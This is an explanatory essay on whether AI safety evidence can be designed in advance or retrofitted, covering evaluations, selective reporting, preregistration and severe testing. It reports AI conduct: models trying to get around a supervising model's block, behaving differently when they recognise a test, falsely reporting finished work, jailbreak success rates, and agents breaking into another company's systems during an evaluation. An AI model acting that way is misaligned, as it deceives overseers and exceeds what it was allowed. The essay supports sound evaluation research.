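# Can AI safety evidence be retrofitted, or must evaluations be designed in advance?

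## What counts as retrofitted safety evidence?

Retrofitted safety evidence is evidence used to support a safety claim it was not designed to test, or evidence collected after the claim was made or the product was released. In artificial intelligence, a safety claim is a statement that a model, as deployed, poses no more than a stated level of risk. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make such claims when they release models and support them with test scores, experiments with volunteers, records of use and written argument. Some of this material follows a plan written before any results were in, but outsiders often cannot tell how much. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent reports from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers had picked the tests they reported, or whether they had run others and left them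 out.

### The basic terms

An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do, or tends to do, run to inform a decision. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Such results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability, since a poor prompt or a small budget can make a capable model look harmless. Some evaluations also measure people, such as uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

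A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September and changed it on three later dates that month. On 9 September it clarified which of its alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) it had built after training. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because the earlier run had been misconfigured.

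A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. Nine of them use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework contains a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra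 had reached it.

The safety case, which comes from engineering, is older than any of these. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the practice in six British industries, including nuclear power, railways and defence. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed it for advanced AI models. AISI lists three ingredients: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The closest to a worked example at an AI company is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that the company's own models might act against human interests in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible.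 They avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the risk they found, rather than arguing that it met a level set in advance.

### Five things that can be late

A choice is prespecified if the team fixed it in writing before seeing the relevant results, and post hoc if the team made it afterwards. Preregistration means depositing a prespecified plan, with a date that others can check, before the data exist or before anyone has seen them. A single evaluation involves several such choices, which may be made at different times. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for prespecified hypotheses, analysis plans, thresholds and decision rules, along with any deviations from them. To judge retrofitted evidence, it helps to separate the claim, the test, the data, the analysis, and the threshold that turns a result into a decision.

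Developers can revise a safety claim after seeing the evidence. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. That revision seems reasonable. Revision becomes a problem when a developer narrows the claim until it fits the results, for example by changing "safe to release" to "safe on the tasks we tried".

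A test can be created after a model is trained or revised after its own results are known, and these have nearly opposite effects. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI built a test of what the model does when a second, supervising model blocks one of its actions. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to get around the block, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. Building the test after training was an advantage because Astra could not have trained on it. Evaluators keep held-out tests from the model and its developers until they use them for the same reason.

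Choosing a new test because of the score on the old one needs more care. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. A lower score on that version would have helped a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label, so it matters that OpenAI gave its reason for the new test and also published the perfect score.

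Data can be retrofitted as safety evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, drew on measurements of the model's abilities that the reviewers had not collected for the review. The reviewers also wrote that they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Data collected after release can be very good, since real users do things that no tester thought of, but these data came too late to inform the release. A severe test is one that would very probably have exposed a flaw if it were there, and a few weeks without a major incident are not such a test when the feared behaviour is rare or easy to hide.

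Safety evidence can be retrofitted by choosing the analysis after seeing the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a preregistered study of six models, with 60,112 scored answers and a language model as the judge. Applied to the same answers, a cruder rule that spots refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings it was checked against. Someone who chooses the scoring rule after seeing both sets of results can therefore choose the finding. Unlike a discarded test, a late analysis leaves the raw answers available for others to rescore.

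METR made a minor complaint that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often Claude Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave to count against the company's conclusion. Without such a threshold, a developer can accept almost any rate. But the missing threshold doesn't invalidate the measurement. If the developer publishes the full result, a reader who thinks 2% is too high can apply a stricter limit.

The selection process is the way the reported tests, runs and analyses were chosen from all those that were done or could have been. It can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. How much a late choice weakens the evidence depends mostly on whether the person choosing had already seen the results and whether outsiders can find out what that person passed over. A new analysis of a complete, open archive does fairly well on both criteria, while a replacement test does badly if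 the original is no longer available, however carefully the team ran the new one.

### One model, from training to use

Take an invented model, Heron, and follow it for a little over a year.

In January, before training Heron, the developer publishes a safety framework with two thresholds. If Heron can complete more than 20% of a set of network break-in tasks, it needs stronger safeguards. If it falsely reports finishing the work in more than 1% of office tasks, the developer will withhold it.

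In June, after training is complete but before testing begins, the team writes down 50 break-in tasks, the number of attempts at each, the scoring rule and a first set of office tasks. It deposits this plan with a registry that records the date.

Heron completes 8 of the 50 break-in tasks, or 16%. This is the planned test, and all five items were in place before anyone saw the score. The result can still be wrong. If the testers gave Heron poor tools, 16% understates its ability whether or not the test was planned in advance.

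Heron does worse on the office tasks, making false reports in 4% of runs. The team reads through the failures, decides that the scenarios were unrealistic, and writes better ones. The rate falls to 0.5%, and the team includes only that figure in the system card. The team may be right about the realism, but nobody would have searched the scenarios so hard for faults if the first figure had been 0.5%. The second figure therefore deserves less trust than the same number from the planned test. The developer could repair some of the damage by publishing both figures and by running the new scenarios on an older model known to make false reports. If that model also passes, the new scenarios are too easy.

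*After release.* Heron goes on sale in August. In October an outside researcher asks whether it ever used passwords it came across. The team still has 30,000 transcripts from June, including the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. The runs predate the question, so nobody could have arranged them to produce a comforting answer. But the team could still bias the search by trying five definitions of "used a password" and reporting the one with the fewest hits. To prevent that, it can write the definition and the counting rule before opening the files. Medical researchers call this kind of work a prospective-retrospective study, meaning a new analysis, planned in writing beforehand, of material stored from an earlier well-designed study. Even then, a count of zero would show little if the June tasks seldom gave Heron access to a password.

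The following February, six months after release, the developer writes a safety case for Heron. The claim and the argument date from after release, but some of the evidence is older. The result of 8 in 50 is as credible as it was in July, and including the 0.5% figure in a longer document doesn't make it more credible. The six months of incident reports are new and useful, but if Heron was dangerous, people were exposed to that danger while the reports accumulated. The developer also knows that an unfavourable conclusion would mean withdrawing a product that customers rely on.

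*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises a related objection, that in much of the work on AI safety cases, developers assemble the justification after the system exists. The paper compares this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument for its safety. Anthropic's pilot report partly resembles Heron's February document, because Claude Opus 4 was already in use when Anthropic (2025) closed the evidence on 20 August and finalised the text on 26 October. However, nothing in the company's policy depended on the outcome, because the model had not crossed the threshold that would have required a safety case.

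### Three kinds of safety claim

Heron's break-in test and its office tasks bear on different claims. A developer may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that the safeguards hold, or that the model has no harmful tendencies. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the pilot report, Bowman (2025) described much the same division as three pillars (capability, control and alignment) and found it inadequate for current models. The pilot report combines the pillars. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities, but did not think those points were sufficient on their own.

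The simplest safety claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and AISI wrote in 2024 that such claims were enough for the most severe risks from the models of that time. AISI's Zero Energy test measured only ability, because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards. If a model did something dangerous in an old test, that result still shows it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers had not yet found the right method.

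Once a model has a dangerous ability, as Astra does in hacking, the developer has to rely on safeguards and the model's tendencies. Attackers change their methods to get past safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI has also made a plainly retrofitted claim about safeguards. Earlier in 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cyber evaluation. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded from "retrospective testing" that the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented the incident. Testers working retrospectively know which attack the safeguards must stop, so success is weaker evidence about new attacks.

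Test awareness can distort evidence about a model's tendencies, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning referred to the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this, and because it had three days for the work, Apollo advised against treating the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction, according to OpenAI's system card.

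All three are claims that something is absent, whether an ability, a weakness in the defences or a harmful tendency. A developer therefore usually hopes for a null result, where the test finds nothing. Most researchers, including those in psychology and drug development, want to find an effect, and the usual precautions in those fields guard against finding one that isn't there. In safety testing, carelessness tends to produce the result the developer wants, because too few runs, weak prompts and easy scenarios all make failures harder to find.

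The lack of a statistically significant difference also does not establish that there is none. Gringras decided in advance to count two ways of running a model as equivalent if the data ruled out a difference of more than two percentage points. One change in the software around the models shifted measured safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but still counted as equivalent. In a separate comparison, on a test of factual recall, a shift of 1.0 point was not statistically significant, but Gringras could not establish equivalence because the data did not rule out a difference of more than two points.

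Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how much a null result is worth. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at a worrying rate *p* or at an acceptable rate *q*, and that *n* independent prompts produce none. The odds that the model is the worrying one then shrink by the factor

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)]^*n*

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result multiplies the odds of 0.1% over 0.05% by only 0.77, and it tells us almost nothing about harms that occur once in 100,000 prompts.

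Suppose the question is whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, and the test procedure would falsely report such an output one time in twenty. A single reproduced failure then multiplies the odds that the model has this ability by twenty, regardless of how many other prompts failed to elicit the output. For rare harms, a test devised long after release can therefore refute a claim that the model is incapable of them, even though a clean result on the same test would have given that claim very little support.

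## Does evidence count for less when the claim came second?

Kaur's calculation compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses and does not include when those hypotheses were stated. By this calculation, the results support a claim equally whether it was made before or after them. Since at least the 1840s, philosophers of science have argued about whether this is right, mostly over cases from astronomy and optics.

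According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the older literature called a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Most recent writers care less about the date than about whether the author used the result to build the theory. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) uses the now common definitions, in which a hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being designed to. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it.

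### The case for prediction

The Victorian philosopher William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. Karl Popper, the best-known defender of prediction, did not go that far. He noticed that followers of Marx and Freud could explain whatever happened because they adjusted their explanations afterwards. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, predicted specific observations that could have contradicted it. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we had never heard of the theory. He thought a theory that survives such a test earns tentative acceptance, but that no amount of success makes it probable.

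Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole research programmes. A programme has a core that its supporters will not give up and a belt of lesser assumptions that they adjust when results go against them. Lakatos accepted these adjustments as long as each new version also predicted some new fact. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston proposed that it has negative weight. This explained the gain but conflicted with what else they knew about weight.

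Discounting evidence because it is older than the theory leads to some very odd conclusions. Astronomers knew for half a century before Einstein's work that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and most physicists and philosophers count that shift as strong evidence for general relativity. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, therefore ignores the date and asks whether the author used the evidence to build the theory. Philosophers call evidence that was not used this way "use-novel". Einstein did not construct general relativity from Mercury's orbit, so the orbit supports the theory despite its age.

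Worrall's example of the opposite case is a creationist who believes God made the world in 4004 BC. Faced with fossils, the creationist says God created the rocks with bone-shaped objects already in them. This version of creationism implies exactly the fossil record we find, but nobody thinks the fossils support it.

But scientists use data to build theories all the time, often quite properly, and Worrall has to allow for that. In the early nineteenth century, physicists explained the bands that appear when light passes through two narrow slits by supposing that light is a wave. The general wave theory leaves open the wavelength of light from, say, a sodium lamp. It does imply that the wavelength λ depends on distances that anyone can measure:

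λ = *dX* / √(*X*² + *D*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the slits, *D* the distance from the slits to the screen, and *X* the distance from the central band to the next one. A physicist measures *X* for sodium light and calculates its wavelength, λ. The claim that sodium light has this wavelength came after the data and was derived from them, yet the data support it very strongly for anyone who accepts the wave theory. The measurement doesn't support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would just have led to a different wavelength. Similarly, the fossils support the creationist's detailed story only for someone who already believes the general one.

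The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that this makes evidence a personal matter, since two scientists could reach the same theory by different routes and only one of them might have used the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall answered that the question is whether anyone needed the data to reach the theory, not whether a particular scientist happened to use them.

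*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives a more practical reason for distrusting accommodation. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every point probably fits some of the errors along with the pattern and will do badly on new points, a problem called overfitting. In the paper's example, Penny forms a theory from the first part of a data set and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all the data before she forms hers. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to trust hers more, because an overfitted theory would probably have predicted the second part badly.

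If we can look at both theories, though, we can check for overfitting directly. One method, from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, scores a model *M* as

log Pr(data | *L*(*M*)) − *k*

where *L*(*M*) is the version of the model that fits the data best and *k* is the number of parameters its author could adjust. Each extra parameter costs a point, so another bend in Annie's curve has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth having. Once we have both scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted what.

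The philosopher Patrick Maher invented a case in which the timing of a prediction matters a great deal. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another names all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the second person about the last toss, since 99 lucky guesses in a row are so improbable that the person must have some reliable method. Another philosopher, Marc Lange, changed the case so that the 99 results alternate strictly between tails and heads. The two people now seem about equally believable, because anyone can see the pattern. The early prediction was valuable in Maher's version because it was our only sign that there was a pattern.

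### The case that timing is irrelevant

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions served mainly "to impress the ignorant vulgar", and said he was surprised that scientific thinkers gave them any weight. John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He explained that people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for proposing it, and that reason and the data together make the hypothesis credible. If the hypothesis was only a guess, it gains nothing from having come first.

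Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, can put Keynes's point in numbers. For two rival hypotheses and evidence *E*,

P(*H*₁ | *E*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*) = [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)] × [P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂)]

The evidence affects the result only through the last bracket, the likelihood ratio. Suppose two general theories start with a probability of 20% each. The first implies *E*. The second has a setting with ten equally probable values, only one of which implies *E*, and its supporters pick that value after seeing *E*. Both theories now fit perfectly, but the adjusted version started at only 2%, so the first is ten times as probable. This is a simplified form of an argument by the Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson. The adjusted version would be no more probable if its supporters had guessed the right setting in advance, because it started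 at 2% due to the theory's flexibility, regardless of when they chose the setting.

Howson also attacked the extreme form of predictivism, which holds that evidence used to build a hypothesis gives it no support. Ronald Giere had defended that view in 1984, arguing that such evidence never had a chance to refute the hypothesis. Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. You draw many tickets, replacing each one, and propose that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion in your draws. The draws support that hypothesis very well, even though you built it entirely from them. They could easily have come out differently, and then they would have counted against it.

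Dellsén adds that accommodation can also have an advantage. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to fake or massage the data, while one who designs a hypothesis around existing data has much less need to, so the data are more likely to be genuine. Dellsén does not think this cancels the advantages of prediction. A reader may have reason to worry about overfitting when the hypothesis was designed around the data, and about fraud when the result was predicted.

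### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Bayesians have an awkward problem of their own with claims that come second. On their usual definition, *E* supports *H* if learning *E* raises the probability of *H*. Bayes's theorem gives that probability as

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

If we know *E* for certain, P(*E*) and P(*E* | *H*) are both 1, so P(*H* | *E*) equals P(*H*). It seems, then, that known evidence can never support a new theory. Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980. As Eells recounts, Glymour's examples were Copernicus, whose theory drew support from earlier astronomical observations; Newton, who relied on two of Kepler's established laws; and Einstein, who used the orbit of Mercury. Participants in the debate take the Mercury example to show that something is wrong with the Bayesian account, or with Glymour's reading of it, not that Mercury's orbit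 fails to support general relativity.

Howson proposed calculating with the probabilities a person would have had without knowing *E*. For Mercury, we would ask how much the orbit would have raised the probability of general relativity for a physicist in 1915 who had never heard of the anomaly. Worrall doubts that the idea of such a physicist is coherent. The anomaly had been in the astronomical literature for decades, and it is hard to say what else a physicist would have believed without it.

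Garber traced the problem to the assumption that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of every theory. Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit in 1915, but he then learned that his theory implied it. That discovery could raise the theory's probability. Howson later argued that no solution of this kind can work and that the ordinary Bayesian theory never needed one.

Jefferys (2003), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, was blunter and attributed the whole puzzle to an elementary error by Glymour. Working statisticians seem to manage without solving it. They ask how probable each theory makes the observed orbit, and observing the orbit does not raise that probability to 1. Still, the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann call the problem "one of the most troubling and persistent challenges" for Bayesian accounts of confirmation, in a passage quoted in *The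 Problem of Old Evidence*. The dispute is over how to justify the verdict on Mercury, which is itself about as secure as any in the subject.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that timing matters only because of what it often does to a test. People who choose their claims after seeing the data tend to make it easier for a false claim to pass. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, states the requirement in two parts. A hypothesis *H* passes a severe test with data *x* if

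(i) *x* fits *H*, and

(ii) if *H* were false, the test would very probably have produced data that fit *H* less well than *x* does.

The test includes the rule the researcher used to arrive at *H*. If the rule was "look through the results and claim whatever stands out", part (ii) concerns how often that rule leads to false claims.

Giere was right that a hypothesis built to fit the data is certain to fit them, but Mayo points out that it may still be very unlikely to fit them if it is false. For example, a teacher finds the average exam score in a class by adding up the scores and dividing by the number of students. The answer will agree with the scores whatever they are, and it will also be correct unless the teacher makes an arithmetic mistake.

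In a DNA database search, the claim comes late but the test is severe. Investigators with a crime-scene sample and no suspect search the database, find one match, and only then claim that this person left the sample. The same data therefore suggested the claim and support it. Whether the match is good evidence depends on how often such a search would match the wrong person. If the false-match rate is one in a billion and the database holds a million innocent people, that would happen in about one in a thousand searches.

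A researcher could register a plan to show that a drug works by treating ten patients, running a significance test and, if the result is not significant, adding patients and retesting until it is. The hypothesis, analysis and stopping rule would all be on file before the first patient arrived. But Lakens (2019) observes in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* that a researcher willing to collect data indefinitely will always get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect. The test would be worthless even though the claim came first, because the result could not have gone against the claim.

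Many Bayesians would reject that diagnosis. Ward Edwards and two colleagues wrote in 1963 that a given sequence of observations means the same whether or not the experimenter planned to stop there. The statistician Richard Royall held that the chance of misleading evidence matters when planning a study but not when interpreting its results. Mayo (2026) replies in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* that such arguments assume a measure of evidence that leaves out how often the method goes wrong.

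The gap is smaller in practice. If the drug researcher needed 50,000 patients to reach significance, the difference between the groups is probably tiny, and a Bayesian may well take the full data as evidence that the drug does nothing.

Hitchcock and Sober raised a different objection, that Mayo's requirement cannot separate good cases from bad. They imagined Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape and reports that it is 150 centimetres wide, give or take one. If part (ii) applies to whatever hypothesis Marsha would have reported, her test is not severe at all, because she would have reported a width that fitted the tape in any case. If it applies only to the hypothesis "150 centimetres", she passes, but so does a researcher who compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 measures and reports only the one that reached significance. Mayo replies by asking how often the whole procedure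 leads to a false claim. Measuring with a tape rarely does. Searching through 20 measures does so about 64% of the time if the two groups do not really differ, compared with 5% for a single planned comparison.

That seems to me the wrong place to stop, because someone still has to say what the procedure was.

A researcher who measured 20 things may sincerely remember caring about only one of them. Mayo concedes that it isn't always possible to calculate how severe such a test was, and says the person making the claim must show that the test was severe.

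Explaining away an unwelcome result is harder to judge than either of these. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to test whether the sun's gravity bends starlight by the 1.75 arcseconds that general relativity implies. Photographs from Brazil and from the island of Príncipe supported Einstein, but a second, blurred set from Brazil seemed to contradict him. The astronomers discarded that set because they decided that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror.

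The 1919 eclipse astronomers used the same photographs to arrive at the explanation that a mirror had been damaged and to support it. Mayo defends them because the evidence of damage was good whatever one thought of Einstein's theory. If they had been ready to excuse any unfavorable result, the photographs would not have tested the theory. The philosopher Robert Hudson has argued that the historical record gives reason to doubt the explanation about the mirror. Mayo replied that the photographs were suspect enough to discard in any case. The disagreement is now about what happened to one mirror in Brazil, a question that evidence can bear on.

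### The argument over preregistration

Readers usually cannot tell from a published result whether its author predicted it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who already has a result and publicly predicts it as though she did not. Most people feel that she is claiming more support than she has, but no one could tell from the data that she already had the result.

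Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, recommend preregistration as the remedy for this and for more innocent mistakes. They distinguish prediction from "postdiction", in which researchers form a hypothesis from results they already have. Both are part of science, but researchers easily mistake postdiction for prediction because, in hindsight, a result looks like what they expected all along. A dated plan lets researchers and everyone else tell the two apart.

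Critics object to treating preregistration as a mark of quality. Szollosi and colleagues, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), argued that it does nothing to repair a weak theory. If a prediction doesn't really follow from the theory, its success is weak evidence about the theory, however early the researchers wrote the prediction down. Devezer and colleagues, in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021), disputed the statistical premise that using data twice is always wrong. A researcher who accounts for the first use in the calculation can still draw a valid conclusion from the second.

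Rubin (2025) describes two cases in which preregistration does not help readers judge how severely a claim was tested. In the first, readers follow Popper and judge a test by how risky the theory's prediction was, given background knowledge. They can work that out from the theory and that knowledge, without a dated plan. In the second, researchers depart from their registered plan in response to the data, even for good reasons. Nobody can then say how often the procedure they followed would lead to a false claim.

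Daniel Lakens, a psychologist who defends preregistration on Mayo's grounds, can accept much of this. In the 2019 article, he writes that preregistration makes a study neither better nor worse. It lets other people see how severe the test was, and sometimes they see that the study was uninformative. The drug researcher's plan is an example, since anyone who reads the stopping rule will know to ignore the result.

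Lakens also shows how a reader's judgement can change with more information. Some researchers register a prediction that two quantities have a straight-line relationship, but find a curve instead. A reviewer who has unpublished data showing the same curve would have predicted it, and so doesn't count the claim's lateness against it. Then the reviewer gets the raw data and compares them with the registered plan. The researchers stopped collecting data earlier than planned, and the plan didn't specify how to calculate the main outcome. The data set contains eight versions of that outcome, and the curve is significant in only one. The reviewer now thinks it much more likely that the researchers reported selectively.

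This partly answers Rubin's second point. The reviewer still can't quantify the error rate, but knows it is higher than it looked, and would not have known about the early stopping without the plan. Szollosi and colleagues' point is stronger, because the reviewer can't judge from the plan whether the theory was any good.

The camps agree that a reader needs to know the selection process. Worrall needs to know which parts of a theory its supporters fitted to the data, Hitchcock and Sober need to know how many parameters those supporters could adjust, and Mayo needs to know how many comparisons the researcher tried. Even a Bayesian who ignores stopping rules has to work out how probable the reported evidence is under each hypothesis. If the researcher ran 20 comparisons and published only the best, the evidence is "the best of 20 looked like this", and a reader who thinks it was the only comparison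 will get the likelihoods wrong. If the researcher also reports the other 19 results, the Bayesian can ignore the order in which anyone thought of the hypotheses, but Mayo will still want to know how the researcher chose among them.

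## How far can choosing tests afterwards mislead?

How much a reader loses by not knowing about the other tests depends on how many there were and how easy they were to pass. Suppose a model is either dangerous or safe. A dangerous model passes any one safety test with probability 0.3, and a safe model passes with probability 0.95. For a given kind of model, the test results are independent of each other.

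Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.95 and a dangerous model with probability 0.3. If a developer plans one test, runs it and reports a pass, that report is 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.2, times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the developer plans five tests and the model passes them all, the factor is (0.95 / 0.3)⁵, or about 318, provided the results are independent for each kind of model.

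Now suppose the developer runs five tests and announces one pass without mentioning the other four results. A dangerous model fails all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the developer has a pass to announce the other 83% of the time. A safe model almost always passes at least one. The announcement is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one.

| What the developer did | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Odds in favour of "safe" |
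|---|---|---|---|
| Planned one test, reported a pass | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Planned five tests, reported five passes | 0.0024 | 0.77 | 318 to 1 |
| Ran five tests, reported only a pass | 0.83 | almost 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Ran 20 tests, reported only five passes | 0.76 | almost 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

A reader who began undecided should be 76% confident that the model is safe in the first case and 55% confident in the third, although the developer published the same sentence in both. The hidden results may also be the most informative. Each failure is 14 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe (0.7 / 0.05), so one pass and four failures together are about 12,000 times as likely if it is dangerous.

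If a dangerous model falsely passes each test with probability α, its chance of at least one false pass in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − α)^*k*

If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each independent test (α = 0.3), its chance of passing at least one is 51% with two tries and 97% with ten. With α = 0.05 and 20 tries, the chance is 64%, the same figure as for the researcher who compared breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 measures. Selection misleads much less when a dangerous model rarely passes the tests. If α is 0.01, a single planned pass favours "safe" by 95 to 1, and a pass picked from five tries still favours it by about 20 to 1.

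Real tests are seldom independent, because they tend to share prompts, tools and blind spots. Suppose all five tests share a single outcome half the time and are independent the other half. Five planned passes then favour "safe" by 5.7 to 1, down from 318 to 1 with full independence, while one pass picked from five favours it by 1.7 to 1, up from 1.2 to 1. If the tests always gave the same result, both ratios would be 3.2 to 1, the same as for a single test. Overlap makes selection less harmful, but mainly by making the full set of tests less useful. In general, if each of *k* tests has a chance α of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is between α and *k*α.

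Test awareness is a particularly damaging kind of overlap. If one dangerous model in ten recognises every test and behaves well throughout, then passing any number of tests can raise the odds that a model is safe by at most a factor of ten, even if the developer planned and published every test.

### Choices that act as extra tests

Choosing an analysis after seeing the data can mislead a team even if it runs only one. In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) describe researchers who look at their data, choose a reasonable analysis and run only that. Had the data come out differently, they would have chosen another analysis that was just as reasonable. These researchers have not searched through results for the best one, but a chance pattern has had many ways to become their finding.

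In one of Gelman and Loken's examples, a researcher predicts that Democrats will do better on a short maths test when it is about health care, and Republicans when it is about the military. If the pattern appeared only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, that women respond more to context. The researcher could also treat independents in several ways. A real study of men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth found no significant effect in its American data until the researchers dropped two questions. They had a good reason to drop them, because the questions were unreliable in the United States, but a team whose first result was significant has less reason to look for unreliable questions.

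An AI evaluation contains many choices of this kind. The team picks a metric (such as the average rate of misbehaviour or the rate in the worst scenario), a prompt and a scoring rule, and decides which runs to exclude and when to stop. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 50 runs, or 6%. Five runs crashed, including two of the three bad ones. If the team excludes crashed runs, the rate falls to 1 in 45, or about 2%. Excluding them may be right, but the team should have decided that before it knew which runs had crashed.

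A team that makes five choices with two options each can produce 32 versions of a result. If all 32 were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false pass, the team would find at least one false pass 81% of the time. The true figure is lower because the versions share most of their data. Nobody can calculate it without knowing which versions the team would have considered. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research group Epoch AI found that scores shift with the wording of the prompt, the testing software and the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The choice of company serving the model made the most difference.

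*One Capability or Many?* (2026) shows how easily choosing an analysis afterwards can decide a result. The researchers estimated how much of the common pattern in AI benchmark scores reflects the models' release dates. Their plan required the share of variation explained by the main factor to fall by at least 15 percentage points after adjusting for date. In the main analysis, which counted each configuration of a model separately, it fell by 14.9 points. Counting base models, the unit in the plan, gave 24.1 points, and a smaller sample of 58 models gave 16.5. The researchers reported that the result missed the threshold and did not change the threshold. The uncertainty interval for the 14.9 ran from −5.3 to 32.7, too wide to show whether the true fall was above or below 15 points.

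### Selective reporting in AI

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by users' votes. Each user asks a question and chooses between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and were free to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies.

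Two identical copies of one Cohere model were entered to measure the advantage. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

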